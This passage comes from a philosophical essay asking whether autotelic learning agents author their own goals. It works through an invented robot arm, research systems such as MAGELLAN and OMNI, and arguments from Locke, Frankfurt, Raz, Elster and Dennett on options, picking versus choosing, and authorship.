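Removing throwing doesn't change the arm's chances of drawing its other goals. If the arm had any authorship over its goals before, it is hard to see how removing a goal it would not have drawn could take that away. Removing pushing makes a slight difference, but the arm still has two quite different goals, and its history still explains why it favours stacking.

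Removing folding is a bigger loss, because the arm now stacks every time and would do so under any selection criterion. Its designers could replace learning progress with a preference for easy or rare goals, and the arm would still stack. The criterion no longer explains the goal, so any authorship that depended on the criterion is gone. Premise 2 looks right in this case, since whoever left stacking as the only goal has settled what the arm will aim at.

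The number of goals left is a poor measure of how much the arm has lost. Suppose the designers start again with all four goals and remove only stacking. Three goals remain, but the arm now draws folding 91% of the time and pushing the other 9%. Removing stacking, the goal it drew most often, changes its behaviour far more than removing both throwing and pushing would.

The result for one goal also depends on the loop requiring the sampling policy to return a goal every time. If the arm could do nothing whenever no goal met some minimum of learning progress, its criterion would still make a difference with only stacking left, because the arm would stack while it was improving and stop when it wasn't. Being able to decline a goal therefore partly makes up for having no alternatives.

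### Locke's locked room

The shrinking space suggests that some missing alternatives don't matter. Philosophers have considered the same possibility for people, usually when asking whether someone can act voluntarily or responsibly without being able to do otherwise.

In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689), John Locke imagines that someone carries a sleeping man into a room with a person he has been longing to see, then locks the door. The man wakes up, is delighted with the company and stays willingly. Locke concludes that he stays voluntarily but is not at liberty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke On Freedom*, Locke treats freedom as a two-way power. To be free with respect to leaving, the man must be able to leave if he wills to leave and to stay if he wills to stay. His stay is voluntary if his own act of will causes it.

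Even if the lock would have kept the man in the room anyway, his will can still cause him to stay, because one event can have two causes, each sufficient by itself. A more serious objection is that staying in the room is different from deciding to stay. The man couldn't avoid staying, so it isn't clear that we should hold him responsible for it. He is plausibly responsible for deciding to stay, but he could have decided otherwise and tried the door. If this objection is right, he isn't responsible for anything he couldn't avoid.

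In Locke's example, a man willingly stays in a room without knowing that it is locked. An agent's goal is more like his decision to stay than like his staying. The lock limits what he can achieve but doesn't change his goal space, since he can still aim to leave. The example therefore gives good reason to think that an aim can be a person's own even when every alternative would fail. It doesn't settle whether the man's aim would be his own if he couldn't form the idea of leaving.

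Locke holds that a person can will only what they take to be in their power. A man may prefer flying to walking, he says, but nobody would say that he ever wills to fly. If Locke is right, a prisoner who learns that the door is locked may still wish to walk out but can no longer will it. People's beliefs about what they can reach may therefore limit what they consider, even when they can still represent the alternatives.

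### Frankfurt's unused intervener

Harry Frankfurt, whose work on second-order desires underlies the endorsement test, devised a case in which even the decision is unavoidable. In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (Frankfurt, 1969), a man called Black wants Jones to perform a certain action but would prefer not to reveal his involvement. Black waits until Jones is about to make up his mind. If Jones is going to decide on anything else, Black will force the decision he wants, perhaps with a potion or by manipulating Jones's brain. But Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing.

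Jones could not have decided or acted otherwise, but Frankfurt holds that he is just as responsible as he would have been without Black. Without Black, Jones would have done the same thing for the same reasons, so Black's readiness to intervene does not help explain what Jones did. Frankfurt concludes that a lack of alternatives excuses a person only if it was the sole reason he acted as he did.

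The case has the same structure as some ordinary ones, although critics have complained that it is too strange to teach us much about ordinary responsibility. For example, a learner driver steers right in a car with dual controls. Her instructor wants her to go right and would have taken over if she had begun to steer any other way. She still seems responsible for the turn.

Frankfurt was writing about moral responsibility, which isn't the same as authorship, but his test of explanation works well for authorship too. The test is whether the agent has a goal because of a gap in its goal space or would have had that goal anyway. Removing throwing from the arm's goal space is like adding Black to Frankfurt's example, because the arm would not have sampled throwing even if it could have.

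The test gives a more surprising result if the arm always takes the goal with the highest learning progress. Stacking currently has the highest, so removing the other three goals from the arm's space makes no difference at first. By Frankfurt's standard, the arm's present goal is as much its own as before. But once its progress at stacking levels off, an arm with all four goals could move on to folding, whereas an arm with only stacking would have to continue. The restriction may therefore completely explain the arm's later goal, even though it doesn't explain the present one.

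Frankfurt's case also leaves the goal space intact. Jones can conceive of the alternative, which is why Black has to watch for signs that he is about to choose it. To test the goal space, we would have to imagine that Black had removed the idea from Jones's mind beforehand. If Jones would have dismissed the idea, its absence makes as little difference as Black does. But its absence explains what he did if he would have acted on it, even if he reasoned well from the ideas he had. To tell these cases apart, we would need to know how Jones would respond to an idea he has never had, and neither his behaviour nor his honest testimony is likely to settle that.

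### Raz's part author

The best support for the argument from the goal space comes from Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the source of the phrase "part author". Burra (2016) explains in *Another Look at the Revisionist Challenge to Liberty* that Raz is more interested in the autonomy of a whole life than in that of a single decision. An autonomous life is marked by what it is, how it came about and "by what it might have been". On this view, unused alternatives contribute to authorship even if they don't explain any particular act.

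Raz sets three conditions for an autonomous life. A person needs certain mental abilities, including rational competence, the ability to plan and some self-awareness. She needs an adequate range of options. She also needs independence, meaning that nobody subjects her will to theirs by coercion or manipulation.

Raz illustrates the need for adequate options with two invented people. The Man in the Pit has fallen into a hole with enough food and water to live on. He can make many choices, but only trivial ones, such as whether to eat now or later. The Hounded Woman shares an island with a fierce animal that constantly hunts her. Her choices are far from trivial, but she can think only about how to stay alive. Raz judges that neither is autonomous.

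An adequate range must therefore include choices with lasting consequences, such as a career, as well as small everyday ones. It must be varied enough to let people do what they have an innate drive to do, such as move around, use their imagination and occupy their minds. And it must not consist of one option that lets a person keep the life they already have and others that would probably force them to give it up. If someone threatens to break a pianist's fingers unless he complies, the pianist's options are inadequate, even if he could live a satisfactory life without the piano.

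The arm's original four goals fall short of these standards. They are all short exercises with objects on a table, and choosing one has no lasting consequences beyond a change in skill. Raz's standards are for human lives, so they need adjusting before we apply them to an arm. But his reasoning suggests why a sampling policy that nobody interferes with may not be enough for authorship, since the man in the pit also decides for himself what to do next.

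Raz's examples still give only indirect support to the argument from the goal space. The man in the pit can imagine being a farmer or an explorer but can't reach either life. The hounded woman can imagine many projects but can't consider them without risking her life. Both can represent what they are missing, as can Locke's prisoner and Frankfurt's Jones. A person who couldn't even represent the alternatives would, I think, be worse off, since she could neither protest at losing them nor work towards getting them back. This extends Raz's view, but his cases don't establish it.

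Raz also does not require people to author their options. He holds that some options exist only because a society maintains them. Someone can design buildings alone, but being an architect, like being married, depends on institutions and on other people's recognition. A person who chooses to become an architect has not created the profession, and it would be strange to call her choice someone else's for that reason. So Raz's account supports requiring an adequate goal space but does not support Premise 2.

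### How much is adequate?

In *Autonomy and Options*, the philosopher Steven Wall accepts that autonomy needs options but criticizes Raz's standard of adequacy. He thinks its test of variety is too easy to pass. The Old Order Amish, a traditionalist religious community, give their members opportunities to exercise their bodies, minds and affections, but Wall doubts that the members' options are adequate. Raz's test is also based on drives that all humans share, whereas people differ in what they need to live on their own terms. Finally, a range of options can be adequate without being the best available. If we care about someone's autonomy and can give them one more option that would engage them, we have some reason to do so even if their options are already adequate.

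Wall doesn't conclude that more options are always better, because some are so tempting that they would draw a person away from plans she cares about. He also argues that a person's history can make certain options vital to her. A man who has built his life around family farming needs that option to remain open, and a long list of other occupations won't replace it. This fits the result of removing stacking from the arm, where the loss depended on what the arm already favoured and not on how many goals were left.

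David Enoch criticises a different part of Raz's account in *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* (2025). Raz holds that autonomy is valuable only in pursuit of the good, and that bad options do not matter to its value. Enoch argues that both claims are too strong. If he is right, we can't judge a range of options solely by the worthwhile ones it contains. Wall supports this conclusion by suggesting that choosing something worthwhile while deliberately passing over something worthless may make a person more autonomous.

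This matters when designers leave harmful goals out of an agent's space. An arm that can't represent hitting a bystander is safer in one respect, but its harmlessness is no evidence of its standards, because it has not rejected that goal. The person who refuses to torture for money shows a standard because she understands the offer. Designers may still have excellent reasons to exclude the goal, and doing so needn't stop the arm from being the author of the goals it pursues.

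Wall and Frankfurt also seem to disagree about a person who has only one real option but would have chosen it from any number of options. Frankfurt's reasoning suggests that the missing options make no difference to her responsibility. Wall says that her life lacks something even if it suits her perfectly, because she doesn't control whether she gets what she wants. He cites Thomas Hurka's point that an autonomous choice has two effects, realising one option and blocking the others. Locke's prisoner doesn't block the option of leaving, because the lock already blocks it.

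The two views are compatible, because a person can be responsible for an act without having much control over the course of her life. The weak self-determination claim concerns who assigns the next goal, so it can hold even if the goal space is very narrow. The middle claim, that the agent's own standards explain what it pursues over time, is harder to satisfy when the space is that narrow.

### When options shape the standard

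So far, the agent's options have changed while its standard has stayed the same. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the political theorist Jon Elster described how a restriction can change the standard too. The title comes from the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster called this an adaptive preference, one that adjusts to what is available without the agent choosing or noticing the change. He distinguished it from deliberately training oneself to want what one can have.

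The problem of origins arises with any shortage of options, not only with oppression, because people can adapt their preferences to what is available. A person may like the only option she has, and approve of liking it, because the restriction produced the standard she judges by. Enoch observes in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* (2020) that people usually form their preferences, and give their consent, under heavily restricted options. Since this is true of nearly everyone, restriction alone can't make a preference inauthentic. For example, a teenager who would most like to compose may find she has little musical talent but a gift for philosophy, and come to prefer philosophy. Few people would say this preference isn't hers.

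The arm as described can't have adaptive preferences, because removing folding changes which goal ranks highest but the criterion is still learning progress. A modified arm could have something similar. Suppose it learns how much to value each kind of object from the goals it has practised, and that this value declines with disuse. If its designers remove folding for a month, the value it gives to cloth may fall almost to zero, and the arm will then ignore folding when they restore it. The change to the goal space has changed the selection criterion, even though nobody edited it directly.

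Restoring the option is a useful test, but it can mislead. Elster suggested that an adaptive preference tends to reverse when the missing option returns, whereas one based on experience does not. If the fox eats the grapes once he can reach them, his contempt for them was probably an adaptation. The modified arm would keep its preference for a different reason. It never draws folding again, so it never gets the experience that might raise the value of cloth. A fairer test would make the arm practise folding for a while and then let it choose.

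The fox also knows about the grapes. An agent that has never represented an option cannot disparage it, so the option's absence can shape the agent's standard without any such distortion. This case supports the argument from the goal space better than the others do, because the designers' exclusions would affect both the goals the agent can aim at and the standard by which it ranks them. It still does not establish Premise 2, because influencing how a standard develops does not make someone the author of every aim that follows from it. If it did, parents would have authored most of their children's aims.

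### Millions of goals

A much larger goal space might seem to weaken the designers' claim to have authored the goals, because they could not have thought of each one individually. The survey describes one such space, in which Adam Stooke and colleagues (2021) combined relations such as "near", "on", "seeing" and "holding", and their negations, into logical formulas about objects, players and floors.

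A simplified version shows how fast such a space grows. Suppose a grammar has four relations and twenty pairs of things to which each can apply. That gives 80 basic statements, any of which a goal can require to be true or false. There are 82,160 ways to choose three different statements and eight ways to assign true or false to them, so there are 657,280 three-statement goals. With four statements, there are 25,305,280. Some will be impossible, such as requiring a block to be on two shelves at once, but a designer who read one goal per second without stopping would still need about 293 days to read all the four-statement goals.

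The designer foresaw few of these specific goals. If she must have had a goal in mind to be its author, she isn't the author of most of them. Likewise, the inventor of a board game isn't the author of every match people play.

But the designer has still excluded other goals, and she can easily describe them. None of the 25 million goals concerns an object's colour, its speed or another player's beliefs. Combining more statements will never produce one that does, because the grammar has no terms for these things. So a designer can know a great deal about what the space excludes even if she knows very little about which goals it contains.

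A larger goal space also isn't necessarily much more varied. If the man in the pit could arrange a thousand pebbles in any order, he would have far more options than any architect, and Raz would presumably still say he was not autonomous. A space of 25 million arrangements of objects may be less adequate than one of thirty very different activities.

### An adequate space and an authored one

Authoring a goal space is therefore different from having an adequate one. Two more invented arms illustrate the difference. One builds its space from the first hundred outcomes it happens to produce, all small pushes to the left. The other's designers give it a space that includes building ramps, sorting objects by weight, drawing, and folding cloth into shapes. The self-built space does better on the origin test because the arm's own history filled it, but that arm will push something slightly to the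 left whatever standard it uses. In the designers' space, an arm that favours novelty would soon be doing quite different things from one that favours difficulty, so we could explain their goals by their standards.

At a minimum, an adequate space must be varied enough for different standards to lead to different goals. It should also contain goals that the agent's standard would rank highly, or the agent will have to choose among goals that hardly matter by that standard. Designers can meet both requirements without the agent writing any of the space. Requiring the agent to write it would also disqualify people from having goals of their own, since they inherit most of their concepts along with their language.

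Who authored an agent's options can still matter, because of Raz's condition of independence. Raz holds that an intentional restriction always invades autonomy, while the same restriction arising from natural conditions need not. Wall thinks the source of a restriction matters less than most writers suppose, though it matters more when the interference comes from someone closely involved in a person's life, such as an employer or a spouse. Designers are at least as closely involved with an agent as an employer is with an employee.

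Designers can also use the goal space to get an agent to pursue a particular goal without assigning it. A parent who asks a child whether she wants to brush her teeth before or after the story lets her choose when to brush, but not whether to. Designers who know that a robot arm favours goals that offer learning progress could give it a goal space containing stacking and three goals it cannot achieve. No one would tell the arm which goal to pursue, but it would choose stacking almost every time for as long as its stacking improved.

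## The sampling policy and the difference between drawing a goal and choosing it

Drawing a goal without human intervention isn't enough to make it a choice. A lottery machine releases balls without intervention, but it doesn't choose the numbers. People say that autotelic agents choose their own goals mainly because the sampling policy draws each goal from the goal space without anyone intervening. Whether the policy does anything more than a lottery machine depends on what influences its draws.

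### Sampling rules

Most sampling policies draw goals using scores from the selection criterion, usually by making higher-scoring goals more likely. Uniform sampling gives every goal the same chance. The other common rules score goals by intermediate difficulty, novelty or learning progress. A novelty rule typically estimates how crowded each region of the goal space is and draws from the sparse ones.

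One weakness of intermediate difficulty, according to *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, is that a goal can seem intermediately difficult only because its outcome is random. If one of the arm's goals were to make a tossed coin land heads, the arm would always succeed about half the time, so the rule would keep returning it to that goal even though it had nothing to learn there. Learning progress avoids this in principle, because a success rate that stays at one half isn't changing.

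Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, define learning progress on a goal g as

LP(g) = Pₜ₊ₖ(g) − Pₜ(g)

where Pₜ(g) is the agent's present probability of achieving g, and Pₜ₊ₖ(g) is its probability after k more episodes of practice on g. This is the ideal quantity, since it measures what practice would achieve. But the agent would have to practise every goal to find it out, which defeats the purpose of deciding what to practise. The usual stand-in is past progress, Pₜ(g) − Pₜ₋ₖ(g), on the assumption that a skill that has been improving will go on improving.

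The assumption can fail in both directions. The invented arm's success rate at stacking rose from 0.30 to 0.50, so its past progress is 0.20, but if its gripper limits it to 0.50, its future progress is zero. Its success rate at throwing stayed at 0.05, so its past progress is zero, but two hundred more throws might raise the rate to 0.60.

Many systems use the absolute value, |Pₜ(g) − Pₜ₋ₖ(g)|, so they also respond to forgetting. The arm drew its goals by this rule while its goal space was shrinking, which is why it often went back to folding, the skill it was losing.

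Under this rule the arm never draws throwing as a goal, so it can't discover whether its throwing would improve with practice. To avoid this, designers usually make the agent ignore the scores in a fraction of its draws. If the arm draws uniformly 20% of the time, the chance of throwing rises to 0.2 × ¼ = 0.05.

The table applies several rules to the same record of practice. The intermediate-difficulty row uses the formula 4r(1 − r) from Zhang and colleagues' robot system, where r is the latest success rate. The last row multiplies absolute progress by the failure rate, as a system described in the survey does, to favour goals the agent is still bad at.

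| Rule | Stack | Push | Throw | Fold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Intermediate difficulty | 0.458 | 0.070 | 0.087 | 0.385 |
| Progress, counting rises only | 0.952 | 0.048 | 0 | 0 |
| Absolute progress | 0.645 | 0.032 | 0 | 0.323 |
| Absolute progress, with 20% uniform draws | 0.566 | 0.076 | 0.050 | 0.308 |
| Absolute progress × failure rate | 0.587 | 0.002 | 0 | 0.411 |

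These figures are based on exact success rates, but a real agent has to estimate them from a limited number of attempts. Suppose the arm uses ten attempts for each estimate. For the coin, whose true rate never changes, the earlier and later estimates would differ by about 0.18 on average, nearly as much as the arm's progress at stacking. With a thousand attempts per estimate, the average difference would drop to about 0.02. Learning progress therefore separates skill from chance only if the agent makes enough attempts at each goal, which is hard when there are thousands of goals.

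### An agent that predicts its own competence

Gaven and colleagues designed MAGELLAN for goal spaces of that size. Some earlier methods regularly retested the agent on every goal, which is very slow. Others relied on experts to sort the goals into groups and pooled the results within each group. MAGELLAN instead trains a language model to predict the agent's chance of success from the text of the goal. The model learns to represent related goals similarly, so an attempt at growing a carrot can also change its prediction for growing a tomato. MAGELLAN estimates absolute progress by comparing the current predictor with an older saved copy. The agent draws some goals in proportion to this estimate and the rest uniformly, with the uniform share falling from 100% at the start of training to 20%.

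The test environment, Little-Zoo, is a small text-only world. Each goal combines an instruction with the set of objects in the scene. Grasping a bed takes two actions if the scene has one. Growing a lion takes at least ten, because the agent has to water a seed, feed the grown plant to a baby herbivore, and feed the grown herbivore to the baby lion. Growing a lion is impossible if the scene has no water.

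There are 19,531,250 combinations, about 92% of them impossible. Gaven and colleagues trained their agent on a sample of 25,000. They reduced the share of impossible goals to 80% because, with the original mixture, random exploration took too long to find any goal the agent could make progress on. Only 25 goals in the sample (0.1%) involved growing a carnivore.

The MAGELLAN experiments compared four sampling methods, training agents for 500,000 episodes with each and repeating the training with eight random seeds. MAGELLAN was the only method without expert groupings to reach a success rate of at least 90% in every category of achievable goals. A method with expert groupings learned faster, largely because the experts had put all the impossible goals into one of its five groups. When exploring, that method picked a group at random and so drew an impossible goal one time in five, while MAGELLAN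 picked an individual goal at random and drew an impossible one four times in five.

This is good evidence that an agent can organise its practice by predicting its own competence. But its designers decided much of what the draws depended on, starting with the goal space. To test adaptation, they also replaced all the goals every 50,000 episodes in one training run with unseen ones that the agent had no part in choosing. MAGELLAN adapted well if the agent was partway through learning to grow carnivores, because its predictions carried over to the new goals. If the agent was no longer making progress on any goal, those predictions gave it no advantage.

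The designers also set the overall objective, the agent's average success rate over goals drawn uniformly from the space. This average gives grasping a bed in one scene the same weight as growing a lion in another. Gaven and colleagues define the best sampler as the one that yields the highest average after a fixed number of episodes, so learning progress is a means to an end they chose.

### Does an agent's history make the draw its own?

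The best case for crediting the draw to the agent rests on the agent's learning history. A learning-progress sampler draws goals based on what the agent has tried, mastered and forgotten, which its designers don't know in advance, so two copies of the arm can come to practise different goals. A uniform sampler's draws don't depend on experience, so this argument at least distinguishes learning-progress sampling from uniform sampling.

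But a goal that depends on the agent's own state isn't necessarily chosen. A person's immune system makes antibodies based on her own history of infections, without outside direction, but she doesn't choose them. The arm's draws also depend on the sampling rule. Every row of the table uses the same record, yet the chance of folding ranges from 0 to 41%. An outside teacher could even run the learning-progress rule on the arm's record and assign it the same goals.

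A defender of the argument can reply that antibodies have nothing to do with a person's aims, whereas competence matters to any agent that is trying to learn. MAGELLAN gives this reply some support. It draws goals based on predictions of its own competence, including on goals it has never attempted. On unseen goals, its predicted success rates were off by 0.11 on average, against 0.53 for a method that tracked each goal separately. A student does something similar when she selects exercises by judging what she is ready for.

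The student can also consider whether being ready for an exercise is a good reason to do it. In MAGELLAN, the predictor estimates readiness, but the designers' formula determines how that estimate affects what the agent practises. The reply therefore works only if learning progress is a reason for the agent and not merely a quantity that affects its draws, which depends on the selection criterion.

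### Picking and choosing

In *Picking and Choosing* (1977), the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished two ways of taking one option instead of another. As Sunstein summarizes it in *Picking vs. Choosing*, people choose when what they take is "determined by the differences in one's preferences over" the alternatives. They pick when they are indifferent between the alternatives and so don't decide on the basis of reasons. For example, a voter who knows nothing about either candidate for a minor office and marks one name anyway is picking.

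Uniform sampling is closer to picking than to choosing, but it may be closer still to tossing a coin. A voter who picks between two candidates has preferences about many things, which happen not to favour either candidate, whereas a uniform sampler doesn't consult any preferences. Stone (2014), in *Non-Reasoned Decision-Making*, distinguishes randomizing from picking and lists both, along with deferring and judging, among the things people do when their reasons don't single out an option.

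Learning-progress sampling is harder to classify. Suppose we count the arm's scores as preferences, so that it prefers stacking to folding and folding to pushing. To draw a goal, its program generates a random number between 0 and 1. The arm stacks if the number is below 0.645, pushes if it is between 0.645 and 0.677, and folds if it is higher. If the number is 0.66, the arm pushes a block to a mark, even though pushing has only a twentieth of stacking's score. The scores determined only the odds of each task, not which one the arm did.

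Over a thousand draws, the proportions would follow the scores closely. The arm's criterion therefore explains its pattern of practice much better than it explains any single goal. That may be enough for the middle self-determination claim, which concerns what an agent pursues over time, provided the criterion is the agent's own. But it doesn't show that the arm chose to push on that occasion. An arm that always took the highest-scoring goal would meet the definition of choosing on every draw except when scores were tied, when it would have to pick.

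The arm could have drawn any of three goals, but that does little to show that it chose the one it drew. *Two intuitions about free will* (2014) separates the actions an agent can possibly perform from those it can perform with endorsement. On this view, when someone has several possible actions, endorsing the one she performs makes it a choice rather than a chance pick.

People can also have good reasons to randomise. A runner who is bored with her usual routes might number them and roll a die each morning. She doesn't choose Tuesday's route on its merits, but she did choose to use the die, and she can stop using it if she keeps getting the same hilly route. *Decisions about Decisions* (2023) discusses "second-order decisions" of this kind, in which people settle on a strategy ahead of the decision itself. The arm's sampling rule is such a strategy, but the arm's designers chose it, and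 the arm can't abandon it.

### The luck objection

A similar problem comes up in debates about free will. Libertarians, in a sense unrelated to politics, hold that people have free will and that it requires some of their actions not to be determined in advance. Critics object that if an agent's states don't determine whether an action occurs, then the action is beyond the agent's control and its occurrence is a matter of luck. Moore explains this objection in *Libertarian Free Will and the Physical Indeterminism Luck Objection*.

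The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will* gives a more detailed version, about someone who decides to steal:

1. If there was a chance, at the moment of choice, that she would decide otherwise, then there is a possible world exactly like the actual one up to that moment in which she does decide otherwise.
2. Nothing about her before that moment, then, accounts for the difference between her making one decision and her making the other.
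3. The difference is therefore just luck.
4. If the difference is just luck, she can't be responsible for her decision.

We can copy an artificial agent, so we don't need possible worlds. Suppose two arms have the same history, scores and rule. One generates the number 0.30 and stacks, while the other generates 0.80 and folds. Nothing in their experience or standards explains the difference.

Some defenders of free will hold that something about the person accounts for the difference between her possible decisions. For the arm, this is true of only some differences. Its scores explain why stacking was twice as likely as folding and why neither copy could have drawn throwing, but they don't explain why one copy stacked and the other folded.

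Removing real chance from the draw wouldn't do much to make it a choice. Computers normally produce "random" numbers by a fixed calculation from a starting value called a seed, so an arm with a particular seed was always going to fold. But the seed has no bearing on whether folding is worth practising. If an engineer had typed 8 instead of 7 as the seed, the arm might have stacked. The draw is a poor candidate for a choice because something irrelevant settled it, whether or not that factor had a cause of its own.

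Luck also affects the history that the scores summarise. Early successes may be flukes, and earlier draws determined which goals the arm practised, so part of what looks like the arm's own history is a record of earlier random numbers. Luck affects people's histories too, so this objection isn't decisive. The river campaigner might never have met the friend who talked her into the cause. But she could think about what her friend said and decide whether it was right, and her claim to the cause rests much more on that than on the meeting.

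### Dennett's two-stage model

Chance may do less harm earlier in a decision. In *On Giving Libertarians What They Say They Want* (1978), Dennett looks for the point in a decision where libertarians should want chance to operate. His first case is a shopper who wants a can of tomato soup and faces several hundred identical cans. A random process in her nervous system might settle which can she reaches for. This would be harmless, but it wouldn't satisfy libertarians, who care about freedom in decisions such as whether to buy the soup or steal it. Chance at the end of deliberation would be worse, because nobody who had worked out the best thing to do would want a coin toss to intervene before she acted. This leaves the period before she makes her final assessment.

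In Dennett's model, a "consideration-generator" produces thoughts that may bear on the decision, and chance partly determines which ones it produces. The agent dismisses those that seem irrelevant and reasons from the rest to a decision. Dennett's example is a doctoral student who has a week to choose between jobs at the University of Chicago and Swarthmore. Six considerations lead her to accept the Swarthmore job. She then thinks of a seventh and realises that it would have made her choose Chicago.

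Someone who knew all of Jones's settled beliefs and preferences could not have predicted her decision without knowing whether G would occur to her. Either decision would still have made sense, because she would have had reasons for it. Jones also decided when to stop deliberating, knowing that she might have overlooked something. Dennett thinks decisions like this contribute to people's sense that they are responsible for what they do.

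Dennett also thinks the model helps explain why people believe they author their moral decisions. He compares a long division with a proof in geometry. A student can take credit for getting either one right, but she is the proof's author in a stronger sense, because she had to invent it. He takes his account of invention from the poet Paul Valéry, who said that it takes two to invent anything. One makes up combinations, and the other recognises which of them are valuable. Valéry gave most of the credit for genius to the second.

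Near the end of the paper, Dennett points out that the generator doesn't need real indeterminism. The model would work equally well if the generator depended on something arbitrary, such as what Jones had for breakfast. This makes the model easier to apply to computers, which usually calculate their random numbers deterministically.

Alfred Mele, who devised the case of Ann and Beth, later developed a fuller account of this kind. He argues that chance in which beliefs come to mind need not significantly reduce a person's direct control over her decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a problem for such views. It isn't up to Jones whether G occurs to her. If it also isn't up to her that she would choose Chicago if it did, then her choice of job doesn't seem to be up to her at all. One can reply that the step from G to Chicago is up to her because she makes it by her own reasoning.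 Libertarians may find this hard to accept, since they usually hold that nobody controls what follows inevitably from something else. The reply is more plausible for those who think a determined decision can still be free.

### A sampler that proposes and a criterion that accepts

Some goal-generating agents have a similar two-stage structure. In Zhang and colleagues' system, a language model proposes tasks, a formula scores them, and the robot practises the highest-scoring one. If Dennett is right about authorship, the formula matters more than the proposals, and the goals would be no less the robot's own if the proposals were fairly random. But Dennett credits Jones because she assesses considerations using her own intelligence and values, so the robot gets similar credit only if the formula is its own in a comparable sense.

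It also matters when the random step comes. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (Pappalardo, 2026) describes a system that explores grid worlds and picks its goals at random only in the last step. One policy searches for outcomes that the main agent would find hard to achieve, and these become candidate goals. A second network predicts how difficult each candidate would still be after the agent had practised it for several episodes. The system discards candidates whose predicted difficulty is below a lower limit or above an upper one, then draws uniformly from the rest.

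That last draw is like the shopper's reach for a can of soup, because the criterion treats every goal within the limits as equally good. Drawing one at random loses nothing by the system's own standard. The arm's weighted draw is more troubling because it can make the arm push even when stacking scored twenty times higher. Pappalardo's system has a similar weakness when no candidate falls within the limits. It then draws uniformly from all the candidates, and the criterion has no influence on which goal the agent gets.

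### Goals that nobody proposes

A strong reply to Dennett, in favor of giving the sampler more credit, is that an agent can't choose a goal that never comes up. Jones would have gone to Chicago if G had occurred to her in time, however well she weighed the considerations that did occur to her. Philosophers usually begin with a set of options and ask how people choose among them. According to the conference abstract *Options as mentalia* (2026), there is little philosophical work on how that set arises.

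The sampling policy matters less when the agent can apply its selection criterion to more candidates. Suppose one goal is much the best by the agent's standard, but the sampler proposes it only 1% of the time. With one proposal per round, the agent can choose that goal in only 1% of rounds. With ten independent proposals per round, the figure is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%, and with a hundred it is about 63%. If there is only one proposal and the agent has to accept it, the criterion makes no difference. An agent that can reject a proposal and draw again will eventually come across the best goal, but it may take a long time.

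Whoever controls which goals are proposed can steer an agent without changing its selection criterion. An assistant who reduces two hundred job applications to a shortlist of three may affect the appointment more than the committee that interviews the three candidates. If the sampler never proposes a goal, the agent won't pursue it, just as if designers had removed it from the goal space. But the agent can still represent the goal, and could assess it if someone else suggested it.

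Dennett's model allows other people to influence what occurs to us, which he counts as an advantage. Moral education can make some considerations more likely to come to mind without determining what a person will decide. If people's decisions are still their own after such education, an agent's goals can still be its own when designers adjust the probabilities of its proposals. The case for attributing a goal to the designers is stronger if they use those probabilities to ensure that the agent settles on it.

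Good proposals may also deserve more credit than Valéry allows. An average chess player can often see that a brilliant sacrifice wins once someone has pointed it out, but we credit the player who thought of it, because finding the move was a greater achievement than recognising its value. But her experience led her to look at promising moves and ignore most of the others, so she was already applying a standard when she came up with the idea. A program that generated legal moves at random would deserve little credit for finding the same sacrifice. A proposer's credit therefore seems to depend on the standard that guides its search, and that standard could be the agent's own or its designers'.

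The reply is weaker when a criterion can score every goal before the draw. MAGELLAN could do this with its 25,000 training goals, so its criterion could assess each one without a proposal. Its predictions may still have been poor for goals unlike any it had attempted, but uniform draws gave it some direct experience. At least 100,000 of its 500,000 episodes used uniform draws, an average of about four per goal. In the full space of 19,531,250 goals, 100,000 uniform draws would have reached only about one goal in two hundred. An agent can't score every goal when the space includes anything a language model can describe, so it has to rely on proposals, and most of the goals it can represent will never reach its criterion.

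## The selection criterion and the case for placing authorship there

A sampling policy determines which goals come up, and the selection criterion is the standard for judging which of them are worth pursuing. The criterion is easy to overlook because researchers usually present it as a way to make training more efficient.

### Improvement as a standard of worth

The invented arm now succeeds at pushing 96% of the time, so a criterion based on reliability would rank pushing first. Learning progress ranks it near the bottom, because practice raised its success rate by only 0.01. Both rankings use the same record, which doesn't favour either. Designers who choose learning progress are judging a goal's worth by improvement, but it could be judged in other ways. Few people would tell a woman to stop playing a piano piece she loves every evening because she hasn't improved in years.

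Designers often use improvement only as a proxy for broad competence. Broad competence is also a standard of worth, but the standard they built into the agent is improvement.

An agent can also improve in more than one way. According to *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, researchers in the 1990s rewarded agents for getting better at predicting what would happen, and researchers from 2007 onwards rewarded them for getting better at achieving goals. An arm rewarded for better prediction might watch a ball bounce until it could predict where the ball would land, while an arm rewarded for getting better at achieving goals would practise throwing.

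The survey also suggests that learning progress is itself a kind of goal, since an agent that favours one region of its goal space is in a way pursuing the goal of learning about it. The arm's practice tasks would then be sub-goals of getting better. But the survey's definition of a goal requires a representation of the goal and a test for having achieved it, and the arm has neither for getting better, so learning progress seems to be a standard the arm has but can't aim at.

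### Formulas, borrowed judgements and stated reasons

Criteria come from at least three sources. The most common is a formula written by the designers. *ANCORA* (2026), which trains a model on problems the model itself proposes, compared three formulas based on p, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed. One rewards only problems that the solver gets right exactly once in K attempts. Another, 4p(1 − p), favours problems solved half the time. The last, e^(−Kp) − e^(−K), gives its highest reward to problems the solver never solves. Performance reached about 62% with the once-in-K formula and levelled off near 58% with 4p(1 − p), but collapsed from 49.9% to 17.3% with the exponential formula. These were single runs, and any of the three formulas can lead to collapse without other safeguards, so the figures show that designers have a real choice to make but don't establish a ranking.

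Formulas based on success rates miss differences that are obvious to people. For example, a robot could keep improving forever at slightly new arrangements of the same cutlery. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *OMNI*, tried to solve this by using a language model to judge what is interesting. They argued that such a model has already learned human notions of what is interesting from its training text.

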